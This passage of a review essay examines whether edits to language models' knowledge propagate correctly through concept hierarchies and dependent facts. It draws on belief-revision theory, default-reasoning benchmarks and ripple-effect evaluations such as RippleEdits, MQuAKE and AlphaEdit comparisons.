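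The right changes also depend on whether the edit corrects a mistake or reports a change in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first kind of change revision, which responds to new information about an unchanged world, and the second updating. If someone knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both, they should conclude that there is no magazine when they learn that there is a book, but not when they learn that somebody has just put a book there. The same distinction applies to the edit "birds don't fly". If it corrects a mistaken generalisation, old sightings of sparrows in flight are still good evidence about sparrows, but if it reports that birds have stopped flying, those sightings presumably no longer count.

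### Revision, contraction and the choices they leave

The dominant theory of belief change is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set K of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences, and it defines three operations:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply it.
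- Revision, K * p, adds p and keeps the set consistent. A standard definition, the Levi identity, is K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. One first gives up the opposite of p, then adds p.

*Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) extends these operations to theories with defaults. In contraction, a theory that used to imply p stops implying it. In revision, a theory that used to imply the opposite of p comes to imply p. For the snail's shell, deleting the top default is a contraction and reversing it is a revision. Deleting the cephalopod exception is also a revision, even though the developer only removes a statement, because the answer about squids changes from "no shell" to "shell".

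AGM constrains contraction but doesn't fully determine its result. Suppose K contains "Fred is a cephalopod" and "cephalopods are molluscs", and we want to remove "Fred is a mollusc". We also have to remove one of the first two sentences, because together they imply the one we want to remove. Researchers who apply this requirement to language models call it deep unlearning. Either choice gives an acceptable result, and neither result contains the other, so the principle of losing as little as possible doesn't determine which to choose. AGM uses a selection function to pick the best of the largest subsets of K that don't imply p. Contraction then keeps the sentences that all the chosen subsets share.

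Gärdenfors proposed choosing which belief to give up by epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how useful they are for explanation and inquiry. Laws of nature generally rank above single facts, so we would give up the belief that Fred is a cephalopod and keep the belief that cephalopods are molluscs. But a ranking that protects general statements is little help to a developer who wants to change one. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) points out that the theory requires such a ranking but offers little guidance on how to get it from users, data or experts. It also notes that exact AGM revision is computationally intractable in the worst case.

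The most criticized AGM rule for contraction is recovery, which requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores every belief lost in between. The Encyclopedia's counterexample is a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. The reader then finds out that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that she had a child. When a reliable source later says that she did have one, recovery requires the reader to believe in both the son and the daughter again, though the only evidence for them was the novel. Recovery would be awkward for unlearning, since a developer who removed some details would not want them back as soon as the model relearned the general statement. Contraction avoids recovery if it works on a belief base, which lists the independently held beliefs without all their consequences.

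Defaults also cause difficulty for AGM, which requires that if new information doesn't contradict our existing beliefs, we add it and keep them all. Suppose we believe that Fred is a mollusc and therefore has a shell, and then learn that he is a cephalopod. This contradicts nothing we believed, but we should stop believing he has a shell. *A Program-Level Approach to Revising Logic Programs under the Answer Set Semantics* (2010) treats this rule and the one before it in the usual list as inappropriate for reasoning with defaults. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* instead holds the defaults fixed and revises only the beliefs drawn from them. It describes revising the defaults themselves as a separate process, and an edit to "birds fly" belongs to that process.

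*Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision* (2023) describes two methods from the 1990s for revising a default, which give different results for the nautilus. Both work on an ordering of cases from most to least normal, much like the ranks in rational closure. To reverse the mollusc default, Boutilier and Goldszmidt's method moves only the most normal molluscs with and without shells. Nautili are further down the ordering, so they keep their shells, as in the table. Nayak and colleagues' method has the same effect as making every case that fits "if it is a mollusc, it has no shell" more normal than every case that doesn't. A nautilus with a shell doesn't fit, so nautili lose their shells. The first method treats the edit as a statement about typical molluscs, while the second lets it override every exception below. If the edit is only "molluscs have no shell", either interpretation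 is possible.

### How wide should an exception be?

Sometimes a change starts at the bottom of the hierarchy, when a particular case contradicts a default. In classical logic, one can repair a contradiction only by giving something up. Zhuang, Delgrande and colleagues (2016), in *A New Approach for Revising Logic Programs*, show that with defaults, one can also repair it by adding a belief. For example, if professors normally teach unless they have an administrative post, and John is a professor, we conclude that he teaches. If we then learn that he doesn't, we could drop the rule about professors or the belief that John is one, or we could keep both and add that he has an administrative post. The theory again leaves the choice to a selection function.

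If the repair is to add an exception, it also requires deciding how much the exception covers. *DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) gives the example of a theory that predicts that birds fly, and a penguin that doesn't fly. An exception for only that penguin leaves the theory wrong about the next one, while an exception for all birds loses correct predictions about sparrows. The useful exception covers all penguins, but observing one flightless penguin doesn't establish that by itself, so the example stipulates it.

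DeFAb is a set of reasoning tasks built from the Gene Ontology, a curated database of what genes do. In its revision tasks, a model has to propose an exception that withdraws one challenged prediction and keeps all the others. A program works out every consequence of the proposal. Of the 336 tasks in the test panel, 36 are revision tasks, and the rest ask for a missing fact or rule. Two of the six language models that Cooper and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, solved every task. The other four failed 1,054 times in total, but only 36 of those failures were valid answers that missed the target. The rest were in an unusable form or ran past the length limit.

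These high scores are weak evidence about scope, because simple symbolic repairs also solve all 336 tasks. An exception that names only the observed case passes the revision test because the test doesn't require any other case to change. The checking program does catch exceptions that are too broad. When Cooper and colleagues gave it a deliberately broad exception on the 36 revision tasks, it found lost predictions in 34 and rejected those answers.

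Their proposed replacement adds a transfer set, which contains other predictions that should go, and a retention set of predictions that an overly wide exception might remove. Let W contain the challenged prediction and the transfer set. An exception passes if

(predictions before the change) \ (predictions after it) = W

where \ means "without". In other words, the predictions that disappear must be exactly those in W. If something in W remains, the change has under-propagated, and if something outside W disappears, it has over-propagated. As of October 2026 this version was still under development, with no results for language models.

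The formula is a good start on a standard for edits, but it checks only which predictions disappear. When someone deletes the cephalopod exception, the model should stop predicting that squids have no shell and start predicting that they have one. A model that stopped giving any answer about squids would still pass. A test of edits therefore also needs a list of the predictions that should appear.

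### Testing edits against a Bayesian standard

The mollusc list works as a standard because it contains every statement that matters. Actual edits rarely come with such a list. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber et al., 2024) describes twelve open problems that result from this lack and from the nature of language models.

Five problems concern what the right answers are. What a model should conclude from a new fact depends on its background beliefs, which testers seldom check. Many edits leave several possibilities open. For example, if Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they could both be American or both Canadian. This is especially common with denials, such as "birds don't fly", which leaves open how birds get around. Nobody can list the consequences of a radical edit, such as one stating that the moon is made of cheese. Edits also arrive without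 a source or context to help interpret them, and tracing every consequence uses computation that a model may need for other work.

The tests have three more problems. Even experts may disagree about how strongly one fact supports another. For instance, it is hard to say how likely a new species is to be venomous if it turns out to be a vertebrate. Test sets also include statements too vague to be true or false. Finally, most test sets measure whether a method can replace a true answer with a false one, although developers mainly want to correct errors.

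The last four concern whether a language model has beliefs that anyone can edit. It may imitate many authors with different beliefs, or store text with no tendency towards consistency. Ordinary training doesn't teach it to revise its beliefs, so training it for a few more steps on one sentence may not count as revising a belief. It can also express confidence through the probability it gives an answer or through words such as "I am 80% sure", and an edit may change one without the other.

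To get a test with definite answers, Hase and colleagues used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to write text about a small artificial world. The text contains 100,000 facts, and some properties depend on others. For example, where a person studied affects which occupation they are likely to have. The researchers trained a language model with 83 million weights on this text and also fitted a Bayesian model to it, which calculates exact probabilities from the evidence. Then they gave both models the same new facts. They added each fact to the language model by making a small change to its feed-forward weights, much like a ROME edit.

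One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's place of study to San Salvador University. The Bayesian model's most likely occupation for her then changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model's did not. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the Bayesian model across all the edits after which a dependent answer should have changed.

| Fact | Before the edit | After the edit |
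|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The edited property, for another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The dependent property, for another subject | 98% | 98% |

The edits succeeded and did not affect other subjects, which is all that the standard success and locality scores would have measured, but they almost never propagated to the dependent fact. Across all edits, including those that required no further change, accuracy on dependent facts fell from 93% to 76%.

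Editing someone's university is like reclassifying the squid, because it moves the person into a new class with its own typical occupation. The 1% depends on how the Bayesian model uses the training text, which gave Coates's occupation directly in about ten sentences, most of them with the same answer. The model counts those sentences as evidence about what people from her university do, but not as separate evidence about her. That is correct in this artificial world, where occupation depends only on education. In the real world, ten reports that someone is a producer are evidence about that person whatever university she attended, so changing her university should not cancel them. The result is therefore strong evidence that the edit did not spread, but weaker evidence about how often an ordinary model should have changed its answer.

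Hase and colleagues used a very small model and a single editing method, and they acknowledge that a larger model might do better. Their model also had trouble connecting statements before editing. For two unrelated statements A and B, the probability it gave to "A and B" differed on average by 0.34 from the product of their separate probabilities, both before and after editing. The probability it gave to a statement differed from the probability that it called the statement true by 0.40 before editing and 0.52 after. A model that doesn't connect two statements is unlikely to update one when the other is edited.

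## Do language models inherit properties and respect exceptions before any edit?

An edit to "bird" can change a model's answers about sparrows only if the model already uses the link between the two. Most models can identify a sparrow as a bird, but they may not use that fact when they answer other questions about sparrows. The training text probably includes the fact that sparrows fly, so a model could recall it without using the link. Researchers therefore test the link with made-up properties, which can't have appeared in the training text.

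### Inheriting a made-up property

*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) tests models with questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" Since "daxable" is a made-up word, a model can answer only from learned information about how corgis relate to dogs.

The questions covered 2,016 pairs of a category and one of its members, and as many pairs in which the second item was not a member. Half of these non-members were the items most similar to the category, and half were the least similar. One similarity measure compared the contexts in which words appear in text, and the other used people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. On the odd-one-out measure, a bee is more similar to the average bird (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82), so a model that relied on similarity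 alone would be more likely to say that bees are daxable than that penguins are.

The four models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, all small by current standards. They answered between 79% and 90% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They usually answered "no" when the question switched to a different made-up property halfway through, so they were not just agreeing with everything.

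Similarity also affected the answers. The correlation between a pair's similarity and the probability of "yes" was between 0.59 and 0.68 on the odd-one-out measure, and between 0.26 and 0.42 on the text measure. Part of this is unavoidable, since members tend to resemble their category more than non-members do. But among both members and non-members, the models were also more likely to answer "yes" for similar pairs than for dissimilar ones. Membership still usually decided whether "yes" was the more likely answer, except that Llama 3's average answer for similar non-members leaned towards "yes" on the odd-one-out measure.

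People show a similar pattern. In experiments that Steven Sloman published in 1998, people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that both were birds. Sloman suggested that people might just compare the category with its member instead of consulting a stored hierarchy. The experiments didn't include non-members such as bats, so they can't show whether membership limits what people infer from similarity.

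Rodriguez and colleagues intervened on the models' internal states to test whether they represent membership separately from similarity. They ran a model on two questions, such as one about birds and robins and one about birds and orchids, and copied part of its internal state from the robin run into the orchid run. If that part holds the judgement "this is a kind of bird", the answer about orchids should change to "yes". Because the information may be spread over many numbers, they used distributed alignment search, which learns which combination to copy.

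The copying worked best in the middle layers, at the last piece of the second noun, where it produced the predicted answer in 80% to 90% of cases. The researchers then tried the same intervention on harder pairs, made up of dissimilar members and similar non-members. Its success rate fell from 80–85% to 63–67% on the odd-one-out measure, and by three to five points on the text measure. They concluded that the models' representations of membership and similarity are entangled. The drop shows that the combination they found mixes the two. A purer representation of membership could still exist elsewhere in the model, although the training data for the search should have favoured finding it.

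Rodriguez and colleagues criticise earlier studies of editing for assuming that inheritance in language models depends on category membership alone. This assumption describes the models' behaviour poorly, so it is a poor guide to where an edit will spread. It is still a reasonable standard for grading an edit, because if birds are daxable and nothing marks penguins as an exception, penguins should be daxable too.

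### How the links form during training

Text rarely spells out a whole hierarchy, so a model has to infer much of it from which things share properties. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, studied this with an invented hierarchy that no model could have seen before. They arranged eight made-up entities, with names such as "bisder" and "ruper", in a tree that split in two at each level. Each branching point had two made-up properties, which every entity below it shared. Two entities in the same lowest category therefore shared six properties, two in the same half of the tree but different lowest categories shared four, and two in different halves shared two.

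The researchers wrote these facts as ordinary sentences, without naming any category, and mixed them into the continued training of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. They gave one entity an extra property and never mentioned that property in sentences about its sibling, the other entity in its lowest category. After training, they compared the probability the model assigned to this property for the sibling with the probability it assigned to properties of entities elsewhere in the tree.

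The models extended the extra property to the sibling more strongly than they extended the others. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, so it depended on the hierarchy. After training, a clustering program could also rebuild the whole tree from the internal states of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which it could not do before.

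This experiment tests inference from one sibling to another, whereas an edit to "bird" has to propagate from a general concept to more specific ones. But it resembles most edits in that the new fact is stored in the weights, while the "daxable" questions state the new fact in the prompt. The result also suggests a possible cause of over-propagation, since training on a fact about one entity made the same fact more probable for its sibling, which no sentence had mentioned.

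Models that had seen more ordinary text before the new facts generalised more strongly along the tree, but larger models trained on the same facts generalised less. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a larger model can memorise each fact separately and so relies less on the shared categories. Consistent with this, larger Pythia models memorised the facts faster. A large model might therefore learn an edited sentence quickly without extending it to anything else. However, the largest model tested had only seven billion weights, and developers normally train larger models on more data, so the trend may not continue in today's largest models.

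The hierarchy was also hard to revise. When the researchers regrouped the same entities and continued training, the models gradually lost the old grouping but learned the new one less well than models that had never seen the old one. A few examples in the prompt were more effective, and with enough of them the models generalised according to the prompt's grouping even when their weights favoured another. This suggests that moving a species to a new category may work better in the prompt than in the weights.

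The invented hierarchy had no exceptions, so the experiment can't show whether a model would learn to treat an entity like the penguin differently.

### Does an exception overturn the rule?

A model that learns that penguins don't fly should still accept that birds fly. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) tested this in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* with seven open models from 2023 and early 2024, including Llama 2 and Mixtral. After a model had agreed that birds fly, they told it that penguins don't and asked again whether birds fly.

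They used two sets of statements. One contained everyday generalisations and their exceptions from *Penguins Don't Fly* (Allaway, Hwang and colleagues, 2022). The other contained abstract statements such as "Birds have property P", each followed by an exception, such as "Eagles do not have property P". Agreement with the general statement fell significantly for every model on both sets. Four of the seven models stopped accepting the abstract statements entirely.

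Leidinger and colleagues describe this drop as consistent with human reasoning about defaults. But their introduction says that rejecting "birds fly" because of penguins is characteristic of a classical reasoner, who treats the statement as a rule about all birds. They also say that people keep believing such statements when they hear of exceptions. The models therefore made a mistake by the standards of default reasoning.

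Confirming examples also lowered agreement, so the exceptions can't be the whole explanation. The sentence "owls fly" should, if anything, support the claim that birds fly, yet Mixtral's agreement with the abstract statements fell below 10% after confirming examples. Unrelated sentences, such as one about what hoes are for, brought agreement with the everyday statements below 50% in four models. Only OpenHermes, a version of Mistral with extra training on computer code, stayed above 85% on both sets after unrelated sentences. Many of the models seem to have changed their answers in response to any added sentence. Agreement also fell when the researchers put the added sentence and the question in a fresh prompt, so asking the same question twice wasn't the only cause.

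Some test items make the results harder to interpret. Items about an unnamed property P of birds can't show whether a model loses an established belief, because it has no established belief about P. Also, some of the "exceptions" that Allaway and colleagues generated don't contradict the general statement. For example, they count "Stars produce light" as an exception to "Stars produce radiation", because it shows that stars don't produce only radiation.

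Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 28 models 20 kinds of short argument about particular individuals and asked whether each conclusion was reasonable. One kind, the Penguin Principle, uses a penguin called Tweety to test whether a more specific rule overrides a general one. Another tests for the drowning problem, in which an exception to one property wrongly blocks the inheritance of others. For example, if dogs are hairy and have four legs, a three-legged dog called Fido should still be hairy.

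On the 15 kinds of argument with uncontroversial answers, including both of these, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0%. Versions of GPT-4 scored between 78% and 94%, and several small models did no better than guessing. "Yes" was the right answer for most kinds of argument, which helps a model that tends to agree, and Kirkpatrick and Sterken suspected that some models do. The best scores are probably too high for this tendency alone to explain.

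Many of the models did not distinguish "cats are cute" from "all cats are cute". If only the first is true, it doesn't strictly follow that Chuck the cat is cute, since Chuck may be an exception. When asked whether such conclusions followed deductively, the 28 models on average answered "yes" about 75% of the time with either wording. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered accuracy, by 11 points on average among the models that had scored above 75% without it. In some of the written reasoning, the models treated an exception as proof that the general statement was false.

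### Longer hierarchies and newer models

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested newer models on longer problems. The facts arrive one at a time, and the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" after each one. The names are made up, but the structure resembles the mollusc example. With real names, a model might be told that squid are cephalopods, that cephalopods are molluscs and that molluscs have shells. It should then answer that squid have shells, and change its answer when told that cephalopods don't.

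The classes form a single chain in the linear tasks, while in the tree-shaped tasks each class can have several subclasses and some of the new facts concern a sibling branch. For example, a new fact about snails should not change the answer to a question about squid. A program based on the skeptical theory of Horty and colleagues computes the correct answer after every fact, which is "unknown" if a conflict is unresolved.

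The table shows the accuracy of five of the models. Its last column gives the share of sibling-branch facts after which the model switched to a wrong answer.

| Model | Chain, easy | Chain, hard | Tree, easy | Tree, hard | Wrong change after a sibling fact (easy trees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93.0% | 70.5% | 96.6% | 80.3% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.2% | 74.6% | 95.9% | 81.1% | 1.1% |
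| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 90.7% | 62.5% | 91.0% | 68.8% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.8% | 53.9% | 73.2% | 36.4% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 43.8% | 60.2% | 39.7% | 36.2% |

Facts about a sibling branch often misled the two 2024 Llama models but rarely misled the newer models. A model with a low figure in the last column can still have given many wrong answers. On hard trees, GPT-5.1 changed to a wrong answer after only 1.2% of sibling facts, but 20.6% of its answers at those points were wrong, mostly because it kept an earlier mistake.

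The newer models had more trouble with facts that should have changed their answers. When GPT-5.1 had answered "yes" and a new fact made the right answer "no", it switched 71% of the time. Some models also did worse when more links separated the new fact from the class in the question. Each further link lowered the probability that Gemma 4 31B gave to the right answer by about six points, but GPT-5.1 showed no such decline.

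Reasoning before answering removed most of these errors. Qwen3 32B made the required switch from "yes" to "no" 62% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 91% with it on. GPT-5-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers, did so 99.7% of the time. Step-by-step prompting, by contrast, harmed the older models' performance. The results may differ because developers trained the newer models to reason at length, but the tasks were also different, and Sadhu and colleagues tested only two configurations with reasoning.

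Two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, got perfect scores on the related problems in DeFAb, so the strongest recent models can reliably apply defaults and exceptions when the prompt states all the relevant facts. An edit to the weights is a harder case because the model has to recall the links itself and may also recall older statements that contradict the edit.

### Do people follow the logic?

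Logicians wrote many of these problems to test formal theories, and people don't always give the official answers. In one standard example, heavy blocks are normally on the table, blocks A and B are both heavy, and A is not on the table. The official answer is that B is on the table, because A being an exception is no reason to think B is one. Elio and Pelletier gave people problems like this in a series of experiments that began in the 1990s. According to Allaway and colleagues' summary, the examples and exceptions mentioned in a problem affected which answer people thought was correct.

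According to Kirkpatrick and Sterken, Elio and Pelletier also found that people often resist applying a default to an individual that already violates another. Someone who reasons this way would hesitate to conclude that three-legged Fido is hairy. Lehmann and Magidor defended much the same caution in rational closure.

A model that gives an uncertain answer about whether penguins are daxable may thus be reasoning much as a person would. But that uncertainty isn't necessarily correct after an edit, because a developer who changes a statement about birds usually wants the change to apply to every bird that has no exception of its own. The human experiments can't show whether models handle defaults better or worse than people, because the model studies didn't give people the same questions. Kirkpatrick and Sterken graded their models against expert judgements, and Sadhu and colleagues used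 a program.

### What similarity predicts for edits

If edits spread the way made-up properties do, typical members of a category should follow an edit more readily than atypical ones. For example, a new statement about birds should change answers about robins more than answers about penguins. It might also affect animals that only resemble birds, such as bats or bees. The strength of these effects may depend on the method, since the similarity results come from properties stated in the prompt, while most edits change the weights.

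Exceptions complicate the test because they are often atypical members too. If a model's answer is still that ostriches run after the edit that makes birds burrow, the model may be applying the exception, or the edit may have failed to reach an unusual bird. To tell these apart, a tester needs a property for which the unusual member is not an exception, such as having a mantle in the case of squid. If an edit that gives molluscs a mantle changes the answer about snails but not the one about squid, the model is relying on similarity. TAXI includes typical and rare members of its categories, which allows a direct comparison of how well edits reach each.

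## Do edits to single facts reach the facts that depend on them?

Most research on how edits spread concerns individual people and places, not categories. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), who introduced the *MQuAKE* test, wrote that changing one fact should cause "rippling changes" to related beliefs. Cohen and colleagues, who published a similar test later that year, defined the ripple effect of an edit as the set of facts a model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. They call the size of this set the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit because it also changes the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in Rome. Giving the musician Prince another sibling affects far fewer facts. RippleBench, a later test, uses "ripple effect" more broadly, for any effect on related knowledge.

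### Six kinds of question

Cohen and colleagues' test, RippleEdits, has about 5,000 edits based on Wikidata. Some insert facts that were added to Wikidata after July 2022. Others replace a true fact about a random or popular subject with a false one of the same type, such as changing the capital of France from Paris to London. The researchers chose 54 relations, including sibling, mother and capital, and wrote rules by hand for which other facts depend on each. A program used these rules to generate about 19 to 27 questions per edit.

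The questions fall under six criteria. In the table, the edit makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince. The scores come from edits to popular subjects in LLaMA, a model with seven billion weights.

| Criterion | What should be true after the edit | ROME | In-context editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince | 22.0% | 57.2% |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 37.4% | 85.1% |
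| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe | 16.2% | 67.6% |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson (Prince's full name) include Carminowe | 100% | 100% |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 100% | 100% |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | 20.6% | 78.0% |

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked, and left out questions that depended on facts the model didn't know beforehand, so failed edits and missing background knowledge can't explain the low scores. ROME averages 49% over the six criteria, but the two perfect scores raise that figure. It averages 24% over the other four, compared with 72% for in-context editing.

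ROME also caused a lot of over-propagation, as measured by relation specificity. After an edit to one property of a subject, the model gave wrong answers to about four in five questions about the subject's other properties, all of which it had answered correctly before the edit. Standard locality tests miss this damage because their questions are about other subjects.

The study also covered MEMIT and MEND, and models from GPT-2 to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. In-context editing, which only adds a sentence beginning "Imagine that" to the prompt, had the best results overall. On LLaMA it averaged 81% to 83% on the three groups of edits, while ROME averaged 49% to 61%. ROME was slightly ahead in one comparison, on recent facts in the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX. ROME's scores rose with model size, but in-context editing worked about as well on LLaMA as on the much larger GPT-3.

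Popular subjects were harder to edit consistently. With GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because more facts depend on an edit to a popular subject.

In a sample of 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer only 20.5% of the time. It declined to answer in 45% of cases, with words such as "unknown", and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest. With in-context editing, 71% of failures were refusals to answer. RippleEdits counts these refusals as errors because all its questions require a definite answer. However, after an edit such as "birds do not fly", declining to say how birds get around would be correct.

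A single score for all the questions can hide whether editing helped. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, ran RippleEdits on unedited models as well as edited ones. Under its usual scoring method, which looks for the expected answer anywhere in the generated text, unedited GPT-J scored 54%, and the same model scored 48% after either MEMIT or in-context editing. Many questions concern facts that should stay the same, and an unedited model has an advantage on those. Text matching can also give credit by accident. In one case, a model passed a question about where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked because it later gave Rome as his birthplace. Under a stricter method, which checks whether each piece of the expected answer is the model's first choice, the unedited model scored 35%, MEMIT 50% and in-context editing 63%. Scoring each criterion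 separately, as in the table, avoids the problem with combined scores, but text matching can still give accidental credit.

### Chains of facts

MQuAKE tests longer chains of dependent facts. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Each question combines two to four facts. Zhong and colleagues used a sample of 3,000 questions from a set of 9,218 based on invented changes. A second set has 1,868 questions based on real changes between April 2021 and April 2023.

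Zhong and colleagues kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every unedited fact, and they counted an answer as correct if the model got any of three wordings right. Before editing, GPT-J still answered only 40.5% of the invented-change questions correctly, so it often failed to combine facts it could recall. After editing with MEMIT, it recalled 96.2% of the edited facts but answered only 7.0% of the chained questions correctly. With ROME, it answered 7.4% of the chained questions correctly.

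Asking the model to reason step by step raised ROME's score to 19.9% and MEMIT's to 11.8%. Writing out the intermediate answer probably helps because the next step can then start from the new name. Zhong and colleagues' own method, MeLLo, also relies on intermediate answers, but it leaves the weights unchanged and stores the edits in a separate list. The model splits a question into steps, drafts an answer to each, and checks each draft against the most relevant edit on the list. With GPT-J, MeLLo scored 38.9% on the invented changes. With GPT-3.5, it scored 85.5% on the real changes, even with all 1,868 edits on the list.

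These results support Cohen and colleagues' finding that edits spread better when they are made in the prompt than in the weights. But stating a fact in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will use it in a chain of reasoning. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing*, a 2026 paper on planting false facts, reports that prompt edits and weight edits both usually succeed on the fact itself but do much worse on chained questions, with a larger gap in smaller models. The strongest recent models can apply rules reliably when the prompt states everything they need, so prompt edits may work much better on them than on the models in these tests.

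### Newer editing methods

Editing methods have improved since 2023, mostly at protecting facts that should stay the same. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) compared its own method, also called SUIT, with AlphaEdit and MEMIT. SUIT restricts an edit to the parts of the model's internal state most relevant to the fact. The comparison used 100 separate edits to popular subjects from RippleEdits.

| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
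|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Compositionality I | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Compositionality II | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Relation specificity | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |

AlphaEdit also scored 100% on both subject aliasing and preservation, where MEMIT scored 13% and 7%. Of the four criteria in the table, its largest gain over MEMIT is in relation specificity, which fits its design. It barely improves logical generalisation, and none of the methods gets any Compositionality II questions right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also tested MEMIT on 100 popular edits, using more recent models. On Llama 3, 44% of the edits worked, and those scored 19% on logical generalisation. On Qwen2.5, 99% worked, but those scored only 6%. Both scores are low, but they cover different sets of successful edits, so they don't show which model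 is better.

Better propagation can also come with more damage. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured the two separately for five methods on GPT-J. On average, 63% of the facts that should have changed did, but 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. In their main comparison, they gave every method related facts to edit along with the original one, and AlphaEdit scored 60.5% on logical generalisation with Llama 3. This score is not comparable with the 21.0% above, because the edits included some of the consequences that the model would otherwise have had to infer.

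Chained questions remain difficult for AlphaEdit. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested it on GPT-2 XL with a corrected version of MQuAKE. The edited model correctly answered 48.7% of questions about single facts and 9.5% of chained questions. Two methods designed for chains, CaKE and the researchers' own MCircKE, reached 41% and 49% on the chained questions, so changing a model's weights does not always lead to low scores.

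In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a new fact affects a model's answers several logical steps away and survives when someone challenges it. Simple prompting and locate-and-edit methods did poorly. Fine-tuning on many generated documents consistent with the new fact often worked, but new facts that contradict basic knowledge about the world were less stable. "Birds do not fly" would probably be one of these.

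### Generating questions from mined rules

Writing rules by hand limits how many relations a test can cover. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, automate the process:

1. A program finds the people, places and other things named in a question from an existing editing test.
2. It retrieves facts about them from DBpedia, a public database.
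3. A second program, AMIE3, looks for patterns in these facts and writes them as rules.
4. A language model uses a rule and some matching facts to write a question and its answer.
5. The researchers put this question to the edited model.

One of their examples uses the rule

spouse(X, Y) ∧ citizenship(X, Z) ⇒ nationality(Y, Z)

which means that if X is married to Y and is a citizen of Z, then Y has the nationality of Z. If an edit changes Valerie Hobson's citizenship from the United Kingdom to Australia, the rule implies that her husband is Australian too.

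The researchers tested ROME and fine-tuning on three sizes of GPT-2. They also tested Knowledge Neurons, a method that changes the individual units it associates with a fact, but only on the largest model, GPT-2 XL. They started with 1,000 questions from each of two existing tests and kept 831 from MLaKE and 961 from MQuAKE. The table gives some of the MLaKE results as F1 scores, which measure how many words the model's answer shares with the expected one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

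| Method and model | Edited facts | Dependent facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, GPT-2 Large | 24.58 | 0.45 |
| ROME, GPT-2 Medium | 16.36 | 8.67 |
| ROME, GPT-2 Large | 10.23 | 6.08 |
| Knowledge Neurons, GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 14.26 |

Moteu Ngoli and colleagues emphasise the gap of 24 points in the first row, but the score for the edited facts is low even there. Many of the edits probably failed, and a failed edit can't change the facts that depend on it. They interpret the last row as a sign that Knowledge Neurons generalises well, but the model more likely answered from what it already knew, since it scored almost nothing on the edited facts themselves. For example, the expected answer to a sample question about Carl Sagan's occupation is "author", which is true without any edit. The rule behind that question concerns things that share a thumbnail image and has no clear connection to occupations.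 These results are much weaker evidence than those from RippleEdits and MQuAKE, although automatic rules could still be useful with better filtering and newer models.

### How much carries over to concept hierarchies?

Two of the RippleEdits criteria have the same logical form as edits to a concept hierarchy. If an edit reclassifies a pitbull as a cat, the model has to combine the edited fact with what it knows about cats, as in Compositionality I. If an edit changes how birds move, the model has to combine the edited fact with the unedited fact that sparrows are birds, as in Compositionality II. AlphaEdit and SUIT scored zero on Compositionality II. If the results carry over to hierarchies, reclassifying a concept should work better than editing a general concept and expecting the change to reach its subconcepts.

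There is some reason to expect this, because these methods attach the new value to the key for the subject's name. A question about sparrows needn't mention birds, just as a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't mention Prince. But a model may connect sparrows with birds more readily than it connects a record label with its founder's siblings, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

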